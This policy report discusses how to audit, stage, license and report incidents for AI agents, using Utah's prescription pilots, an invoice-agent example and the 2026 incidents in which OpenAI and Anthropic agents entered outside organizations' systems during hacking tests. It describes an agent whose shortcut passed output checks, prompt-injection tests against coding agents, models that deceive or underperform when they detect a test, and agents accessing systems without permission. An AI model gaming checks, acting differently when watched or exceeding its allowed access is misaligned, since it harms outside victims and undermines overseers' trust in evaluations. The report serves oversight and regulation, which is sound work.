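The reviewers also have to check how the agent did the work. In the lab that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within the allowed tolerance and would have passed a check of the output. The scientists discovered the shortcut only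 when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Such reviews take time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log. A company could use another AI model to read the logs, but that model would make mistakes too, so people would need to recheck some of its verdicts.

A company can also distort an audit by choosing which tasks go into the pool. Anthropic's follow-up study covered only interactive sessions, and the company said the non-interactive ones it left out were a substantial share of activity. That limit was reasonable for a study of how people work with agents, but in an audit of errors it would leave out the sessions with the least supervision, much as California's disengagement reports left out commercial driving.

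### Harm per thousand tasks

The number of harmful outcomes per thousand tasks is the closest equivalent to crashes per mile and the closest to what the public wants to know. But tasks, unlike miles, vary in size, from fixing a typo to building an application. If the invoice agent causes four losses in 10,000 bills, its rate is 0.4 per thousand. If the company counts reading, matching, checking, paying and replying as five separate tasks, the rate drops to 0.08 without any change in the agent.

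Harm can also take months to appear, and the developer may never hear about it. The customer who runs the agent is more likely to know, but may prefer to keep quiet. Serious incidents are rare and their details matter, so individual reports are more useful than a rate.

### Which figures can outsiders check?

Most of these measures depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic wrote that the data in its own study "exists because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it."

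| Measure | What outsiders need from the company or its customers | What outsiders could check themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Session logs and approval settings | Sessions that users have made public |
| Stops by the agent | Session logs | Whether the agent asks for help with deliberately unclear tasks |
| Reversed actions | Records from private systems | Changes undone in public software projects |
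| Monitor alerts | Alerts and the monitor's settings | Whether the monitor blocks test attacks |
| Errors in a random sample | The full list of tasks and their logs | Very little |
| Harm per thousand tasks | Number of tasks and private losses | Harms that victims or journalists report, but not the rate |

The outside checks work best on products anyone can buy. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack publicly available versions of Claude Code and a rival product, OpenAI's Codex, by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. Another laboratory could run its own attacks without Anthropic's permission, which would provide some of the confirmation Willison wanted. Such tests measure resistance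 to particular attacks, but not how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

Public sessions, such as those in the SWE-chat dataset, are also useful. But people who share their sessions may differ from those who don't, and a bank is unlikely to publish what its agents do with customers' accounts.

Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them internal access, but the company may then limit what they can publish. The independent evaluator METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on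 it.

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic proposed publishing figures on how well its internal agents are overseen. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This outside access could make the figures much more credible, but only for as long as Anthropic chooses to allow it. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations adopt an agent only if they get access to logs and a right to independent review, so that they don't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

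### What a report should contain

Whichever measure a company chooses, its report needs at least four pieces of information to be interpretable. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of the event | A payment that is duplicated, for the wrong amount or to the wrong account, whether or not a clerk stopped it |
| Exposure | 10,000 bills in the month |
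| Task mix | 9,400 routine bills and 600 with changed bank details |
| Level of supervision | Auto-approve for all bills; clerks skimmed the payment list and caught 15 of 50 planted mistakes |

The invoice company should also report separate error rates for routine bills and for those with changed bank details. Otherwise its figures would have the same flaw as California's disengagement reports, which did not split mileage by type of road. If it used auto-approve for only some bills, it would also have to split its figures by level of supervision.

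Lin and colleagues recommend deciding, before the system goes into use, what claim the data must support, because a company may be unable to reconstruct exposure it never logged. If the company later changes its definition of a mistake, it could apply both definitions to the same month's bills. Readers would then see how much of any improvement came from the new definition. They can't tell this from Apple's figures because Apple applied its two definitions to different months.

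## Can permission for AI agents be widened in stages?

Permission for an AI agent can widen in stages if the agent has a defined job and someone controls what it can reach, how much it can spend and how many people it serves. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions. Staging is harder with a general-purpose model that customers keep putting to new uses. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it loses control of the stages.

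### What replaces the map

The places, speeds and weather in a robotaxi's operating domain mean little for software, so an agent's limits have to describe which systems it can reach and how much it can do there. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Limit | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | It can read the accounting program and order payments | If one tool runs any command, the agent can do almost anything on that computer |
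| Data | It sees bills, orders and warehouse records, but not salaries | It may decide badly because it lacks information |
| Spending | $2,000 a bill | Many small wrong payments add up |
| Reversibility | It pays only suppliers on file, who can refund a duplicate | A forger changes a supplier's bank details |
| Sector | Ordinary purchases, but not payroll or taxes | Some bills fit more than one category |
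| Users and copies | One company and 1,000 payments a day | One fault affects every copy at once |

Limits are most dependable when ordinary software enforces them from outside the model. A bank can reject any payment above $2,000 even if a forged email has fooled the agent. Legion Health, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, may not use it to renew antipsychotics, and a simple list of drugs can enforce that. Other limits depend on the agent's own judgment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, which works only if it recognizes them. A self-driving car has the same difficulty recognizing when fog has become too thick for it.

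Tighter limits on data are not always safer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic, the company in the state's first prescription pilot, should be required to have access to patients' electronic health records. With the records, the AI could notice a condition that the patient forgot to mention, but a security breach could expose more patient data. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the state's medical board, lists better record access among the state's improvements to the pilot.

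Regulators could also list the changes that need a new approval, as California does for driverless cars. For agents, the list could include a new tool, a higher spending limit, a new sector and, unlike California's, a tenfold increase in users.

### Three stages for the invoice agent

Suppose a software company wants its invoice agent to make 100,000 payments a day for its customers. It starts with one customer, whose clerks carefully check every payment before approving it. They find no errors in the first 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule used for test miles, the company can rule out error rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence.

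At 100,000 payments a day, an error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 wrong payments a day. With a limit of $2,000 a bill, these could cost up to $600,000. The company can't justify going straight to that scale, but it can justify a small step to 1,000 payments a day with a limit of $200 a bill. The same error rate would then mean three wrong payments a day and an average daily loss below $600.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
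|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000 in total | 1,000 a day for 30 days | 100,000 a day |
| Human checks | Clerks approve each payment | Clerks check each payment afterwards | Clerks check a random sample |
| What the agent may pay alone | Nothing | Bills up to $200, to suppliers whose bank details have not changed | The same |
| Highest plausible error rate at the start | Unknown | 0.3% | 0.01% |
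| Wrong payments a day at that rate | Depends on the clerks | 3 | 10 |
| Most they could cost a day, on average | Depends on the clerks | $600 | $2,000 |

The 0.01% in the last column assumes that the clerks find no errors in the 30,000 payments of stage 2. If the true error rate were 0.3%, they would have about a 95% chance of finding an error on the first day, so the company would not have to wait a month to learn that the agent was not ready.

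Refunds reduce the cost further. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier can take the money off the next bill. If customers recover 90% of the money this way, the average loss in stage 3 falls to at most $200 a day. The table leaves out suppliers whose bank details have changed, because money sent to a forger's account may be gone within hours.

There is also much less evidence about those suppliers. If 6% of bills have changed bank details, as in the earlier example, the first 1,000 payments included only 60 of them. Sixty payments without an error rule out only error rates above about 5%. At full scale there would be 6,000 such bills a day, and all 300 wrong payments could be among them. Clerks should keep approving these bills until the agent has a longer record with them. Clicking through thousands of approvals a day would bring back approval fatigue, so phoning each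 supplier on the number already on file would help more.

Bills above $200 also need their own stage. A clean record on small bills is weak evidence about large ones, because people have more reason to forge a bill for $50,000 than one for $50. If the company raises the spending limit and the number of payments at the same time, it will be harder to tell which change caused a problem.

These calculations treat errors as independent, but a faulty update could make the agent pay every bill twice. With 100,000 payments a day of up to $200 each, the duplicates could cost up to $20 million in a day. The company could prevent most of that loss by having the bank refuse payments that exceed the orders on file for each supplier. This limit would work however often the agent erred, whereas the clean record from stage 2 would be weak evidence that the new version was safe.

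### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Doctronic's pilot was the office's first for prescription renewals. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

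The operating domain of Doctronic's pilot is a list of about 190 drugs. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. Legion's pilot has similar phases, but it also sets pass marks.

| Phase | When physicians review renewals | Doctronic | Legion |
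|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the pharmacy receives them | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| 2 | Afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| 3 | Afterwards, for a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. Officials have to judge whether the results are good enough, as with California's 50,000 miles.

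Legion's first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI that agrees with physicians only 97% of the time would pass by luck about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second gate, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, but by then about 30 patients would have received decisions that a physician disputed. Together, the gates are a reasonable test of whether the AI usually decides as a physician would, but they cover too few requests to measure rare, serious harm.

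The same is true of Doctronic's phases. If Doctronic made no serious errors with 1,250 patients, Utah could rule out only error rates above 0.24%. The contract's description of phase three sets no limit on the number of patients. At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious errors. Physicians would review 5,000 to 10,000 of those renewals, enough to discover the problem, but only after some patients had taken the drug.

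### What the first results show

After five months, Doctronic's AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

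The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second physician could overturn the first one's doubts, but under the procedure Fierce Healthcare describes, no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. Even so, 97% would fall short of Legion's first gate. The 91% figure may understate how often the AI was right, because physicians often disagree among themselves. According to Utah's slides for the medical board, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Agreement is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a renewal was right, and Utah will also need to track what happens to the patients.

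The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those handovers too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more cases. That might help patients, but the first results came from the more cautious version. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious after phase one, some of the evidence for entering phase two will no longer apply.

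Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the contract.

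### The dispute over who should have been asked

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards. On April 20, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Alan Smith, the board's head, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians objected to any renewal without a physician's review at the time.

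The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason during phase one, but the board was worried mainly about later phases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the AI must show consistent safety before each new phase, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. The board can only advise, somewhat like San Diego's transit agency in the dispute over Waymo's expansion. Officials did respond to some concerns, and removed at least one drug, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

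Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's own scientists had written a study of 500 telehealth visits in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's about 80% of the time, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Before any patient used the AI, Doctronic could have run it on past refill requests, with physicians making the real decisions. Phase one provides much the same protection, as long as the physicians read the cases closely.

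Utah's permission also expires after 12 months, though the company can ask for one extension of up to 12 more. The expiry date gives Utah's officials an occasion to review their decision, which California's officials lack because a deployment permit there doesn't expire.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns about "scope creep." *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Utah's pilots also included ones from Nolla and August AI. The state was asking the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Even if each pilot has sensible limits, the total amount of unsupervised medical AI may grow faster than anyone intended.

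### How OpenAI stages its own models

OpenAI has set stages for its models based on who can use them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, the model stays in a closed environment. During staff use, the company tests the model's behavior and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by the public.

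Some evidence suggests that the middle stage works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed, much as a safety driver might discover a fault that simulation missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

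Staff are a poor sample of the public, though. They know the technology well, and few of them are trying to make the model steal money. A period of staff use without incidents is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle attacks from outside.

OpenAI also wants developers to document safety before they continue training their most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI set these rules for itself and can loosen them, whereas Waymo needed a regulator's permission to return to California's freeways.

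### How agents differ from cars

A robotaxi does one job, while customers can use the same general-purpose model for tax returns, love letters and network administration, so no test program could cover every use. But a regulator can license a use instead of a model. Utah's contract with Doctronic covers only prescription renewals and nothing else on the company's website. This approach works for activities the law already controls, such as prescribing, but helps little with a general assistant that moves from one activity to another.

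Agents can also spread much faster than robotaxis. Waymo has to build and equip each car, but a software company can start thousands of copies of an agent in an afternoon. A gradual increase in use gives people time to notice problems. Slow manufacturing provides some of that time for robotaxis, but with agents someone has to limit the pace deliberately. Like copies of an agent, robotaxis share their faults, as San Francisco's power cut showed.

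Frequent updates are a problem for both self-driving cars and AI agents. An agent's behavior can also change when its seller has not changed any code. For example, a company that sells an invoice agent may have built it on another company's model, which can change separately. The seller could ask to keep using a fixed version of the model, then try each new version on 1% of payments before switching the rest.

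A clean record is less informative when an agent faces attackers. Weather doesn't adapt to what a car can handle, but a forger who finds an email that works will send it to every customer. Even if we treat Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Claude Code as a random sample, they rule out only success rates above about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would succeed about four times. In Utah, an outside team found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system when users deliberately tried to misuse it. The state relied partly on hard stops that prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Such limits are a better defense than a good average record because they also apply to attacks nobody has thought of.

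An agent running on one server can act in many countries. Utah deals with this by regulating where the effect happens. The patient must live in Utah and the pharmacist must have a Utah license. A bank could similarly refuse payments from agents that lack permission in its country. It is much less clear who could stop an unlicensed agent that only writes emails or posts on websites.

Permission is hardest to widen in stages for open-weight models, whose internal numbers are published for download. The developer can't recall the copies, lower their spending limits or read their logs. The law could still permit particular uses in stages, since a hospital that runs such a model has to obey it. But nobody can reverse the publication itself, so a developer should want stronger evidence before publishing a model than before offering it through its own servers, where it can still switch the model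 off.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it detects a test. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites experiments in which AI systems strategically deceived people or deliberately underperformed on tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests, but engineers had written that deception into the software, where investigators could find it. A model may pick up such behavior in training without anyone intending it.

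This especially weakens the evidence from supervised stages. If the invoice agent can tell that clerks approve every payment, it may behave differently in stage 2 than it did in stage 1. The company can reduce the risk by hiding from the agent which stage it is in and by mixing test bills into ordinary work after supervision ends. The clerks' later checks in stage 2 also help, because by then the agent is paying real bills with real money.

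### Where agents are easier to stage

A company can change an agent's permissions for all its customers at once. If the invoice agent starts paying forged bills, its maker can require human approval for changed bank details again within minutes and leave the rest of the service running, as the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but not from streets. OpenAI has built a central system that can stop the output of a training or research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A stopped agent doesn't block a fire truck, as a stopped car can, but it may leave a job half finished, such as a payment sent but not recorded.

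Logs are also easier to keep for agents than for cars. Doctronic must record every decision point in a renewal so that someone can review it later. A car's sensors also record a great deal, but engineers still have to guess what a cyclist would have done if the car had not braked. Engineers can often rerun an agent's case. The invoice company could run a new version of its agent on last month's 10,000 bills, with the payment tool disconnected, and compare its decisions with the correct ones.

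Such a rerun is easy enough to do before every update. It can't show how suppliers or forgers would react to the new version, so it would replace some of stage 1 but not stage 2.

### Should agents need a license?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European technology policy institute Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who pays when an agent causes harm. At Levels 1 and 2, the user supervises closely and remains mostly liable. Responsibility begins to shift to developers at Levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at Level 5, where the agent acts with minimal human involvement. The proposal is modeled on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under that law, insurers compensate victims quickly, then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

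This gives developers a reason to build good controls without making them wait for a permit. But Tesla's ride service shows how a company can benefit from staying just below a legal threshold. A developer could add an approval button to a nearly autonomous agent and argue that the user was in charge. If users click through nearly every prompt, as Claude Code users did, the button gives them little control. Interface's principle that liability should follow control supports looking at what users can actually oversee, but courts would have to apply it that way and not just check whether the button exists.

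Boddy and Joseph want regulators to require tests before release according to how much "agency" a system has. They divide agency into how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They propose measuring these with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. To lower its independence, for example, the software would repeatedly adjust that activity as

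*h ← h + αv,*

where *h* is the model's internal state at one layer, *v* is the direction associated with independence, and *α* sets how far to push. A second probe would check whether the adjustment had worked.

If an agent's agency could be measured by looking inside its model, regulators could set a ceiling for all agents and lower limits for sensitive sectors, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. It might also be harder for an agent to pass by behaving well during a test. But Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs empirical validation, and the readings might not predict the harms that matter. For example, an invoice agent with very low agency could still pay a forged bill.

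Autonomy certificates are closer to California's permits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes them. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who can only watch or stop the agent. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may work, given its model, its tools and the setting. The invoice agent might have a certificate to act alone on small bills but need an approver for large ones. The certifier would face the same questions about updates and evidence as the DMV, but for far more products.

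Registration is a less demanding option. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Software would check the agent's authority when it acts, and that authority could end at any time. The paper also proposes that organizations deal only with registered agents, which would put pressure on agents from abroad to register. Like a license plate, registration would help a victim find the responsible party, but it would provide little evidence of whether the agent was safe. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some participants would remain outside the system and that it still needs to be tested in practice.

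One of several approaches Utah is considering for medical AI resembles a doctor's career, with federal evaluation of the AI's training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI. A license would let AI do more in medicine, where current law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but it would restrict an invoice agent, which needs no permission today. This helps explain why supporters of AI can favor licensing in one field and oppose it in another.

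The main argument against licensing is that it would delay useful products and favor large companies. Delay can matter a great deal. Utah estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioral healthcare, and some of them would benefit from having a safe way to renew their prescriptions sooner. Licensing would also favor large companies because they can collect evidence faster. A firm that handles 30,000 payments a day could collect the evidence from stage 2 in one day, while a firm that handles 100 a day would need ten months.

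A regulator could avoid much of this by asking for evidence in proportion to scale. At 100 payments a day, an error rate of 0.3% would mean only about two wrong payments a week, and a $200 limit on each payment would keep their cost to around $400. A small company could start with those limits and no license, and would have to provide more evidence only as it grew or wanted to make larger payments. But even a small medical pilot needs review from the start, because a single wrong prescription can kill someone.

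The federal government has not settled most of this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Associated Press in July 2026 that it had not authorized any AI chatbots, and the agency had signaled a hands-off approach. Utah's waiver doesn't cover federal law, and some experts think Doctronic's system falls under the FDA's authority. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. OpenAI has called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements for advanced AI, based on what a system can do. The company says that until Congress acts, it will support state bills, including two in California on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

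## What should companies report when an AI agent causes harm, and who should check?

A company that builds or runs an AI agent should have to report any case where the agent injures someone, enters another organization's systems without permission or causes a large loss, even during a test. The main AI laws require much less. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. A California official said OpenAI's case fell below the state's reporting threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers such cases.

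### The reporting duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest developers do. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, defines an incident the same way, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

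| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
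| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | The Act does not require publication |
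| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline and penalties are the ones the governor's office announced when she signed the law in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary EU code of practice that turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

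California's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation whatever the developer's size. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. The EU's maximum for a company with €10 billion in annual revenue is €300 million.

A California report can also be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

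### Failures below the thresholds

Three of California's four categories require actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The first is death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The second is death or bodily injury after loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

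Most of what can go wrong with an agent at work falls outside this list. The EU's definition is broader, but words like "serious" leave a lot to interpretation, and no court has yet tested the readings below.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent pays $1,840 to a forger | No | No |
| A programming agent deletes a company's customer database, costing it $2 million | No | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
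| A customer-service agent sends 10,000 medical records to a stranger | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| A prescription agent makes an ordinary mistake and the patient dies | Probably not, unless the cause was a loss of control | Yes, if a covered model led to the death |
| An agent under test enters another company's servers | Not in OpenAI's case, according to a state official | Disputed |

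California's $1 billion threshold is a million times the $1,000 of damage that can trigger a federal crash report for a driverless car. Even if the invoice agent paid $20 million in duplicate bills in a day, the loss would be only 2% of the threshold.

SB 53 addresses catastrophes, so it is reasonable that it doesn't cover a misdirected payment. Other laws cover some ordinary failures. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company that loses personal data generally has to tell a regulator within 72 hours if people could be harmed. But that report doesn't have to identify the AI model involved, so a regulator could receive 40 such reports without noticing that the same agent caused every loss.

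### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The public first learned of OpenAI's incident from its victim. In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off, and the models had taken the test answers from Hugging Face's production database. About 700 agents took part in the attack, Mission Local reports. A week after its announcement, OpenAI added that its models had also accessed four accounts on other online services.

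OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations, including a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the organizations and its testing partner, Irregular, on July 27, and told the public on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

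On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that OpenAI's hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI thinks this is less clear. The most plausible argument that OpenAI had to report relies on the law's category for deceptive models, which requires no injury or billion-dollar loss. But someone would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had risen. Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026: *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

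California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state could therefore act without an incident report, but only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public.

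### The EU's research exemption

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against model providers since August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic first voluntarily gave it documents about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

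The companies may have had no duty to report under the Act, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, argues that the duties to evaluate models and report serious incidents therefore begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. The model with the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident was for internal research only.

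By contrast, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, offer some support for this. Recital 97 exempts purely internal use only if the use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into a company and reads its customers' data could fail the second condition.

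The exemption is also harder to apply to a model that is already for sale. OpenAI said its tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on the market. The company could still argue that it was using Sol for research, but the Act's wording exempts models before their release, not all research that uses a model.

California's SB 53 covers AI models in internal use but sets a very high threshold for harm. EU law sets a lower threshold, but its duties may not apply until a model is released. California treated self-driving cars more sensibly by requiring crash reports from the first stage of public testing. A similar rule for AI could apply only when a test affects someone outside the company, so it wouldn't have to burden ordinary research.

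### Who can see an incident?

A model provider often sees only separate API calls, not the whole task or its result, as Anthropic found in its study of agent autonomy. The business running the agent sees the harm, such as missing money or an empty database, but it can't inspect the model and doesn't know whether other customers have had the same problem. An outside victim may know even less, as when Hugging Face stopped an intruder without knowing whose it was.

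Suppose a programming agent deletes a shop's order records, and the shop finds out within hours. The model's provider may never learn of the incident, because the deletion is one command among millions and the same command would be harmless if the agent were clearing out a test copy. A rule that only the provider has to report could therefore miss it. But if only the shops have to report, the provider may not investigate a fault that has affected dozens of them.

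The business running the agent should file the first report, since it usually learns of the harm first. It should send the provider a copy with identifiers for the API calls involved, so the provider can find those calls and look for similar cases. The provider should report patterns across its customers, and any harm that occurs when it runs the agent in its own tests. If another company sells the finished agent, as with the invoice agent, that company should investigate too, because it may be able to see whole sessions across many customers.

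The AI Act already has a version of this for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A business that identifies a serious incident while using one must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. SB 53 requires reports only from frontier developers, although members of the public can also send them to the state.

Sharing the duty to report would produce duplicate reports, and a small business may not know that it has to file one. Duplicates are manageable if all the reports on an event share a reference number. The agent's seller could help small businesses by building a reporting form into the product and handling most of the reporting.

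A duty to report incidents is not enough if nobody looks for them. Anthropic and Irregular were both involved in the tests that went wrong in April, but neither knew about the problem until July. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so that period would not have started until Anthropic reviewed its records. Companies should have to check the logs of high-risk tests regularly.

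### Who should check?

METR's work on Anthropic in November 2026 shows how much an outside evaluator can add. METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report understated the acceleration, which someone with only that report could not have found out.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to trust METR on part of its conclusion. That is better than relying on Anthropic alone, since METR doesn't sell the models it evaluates. But METR was studying the pace of research, which can be summarized without naming victims. A review of an incident may have to leave out more, and METR could not have compelled Anthropic to cooperate with either kind of review.

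After the summer's incidents, OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. OpenAI and the outside researchers published reports on August 26, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

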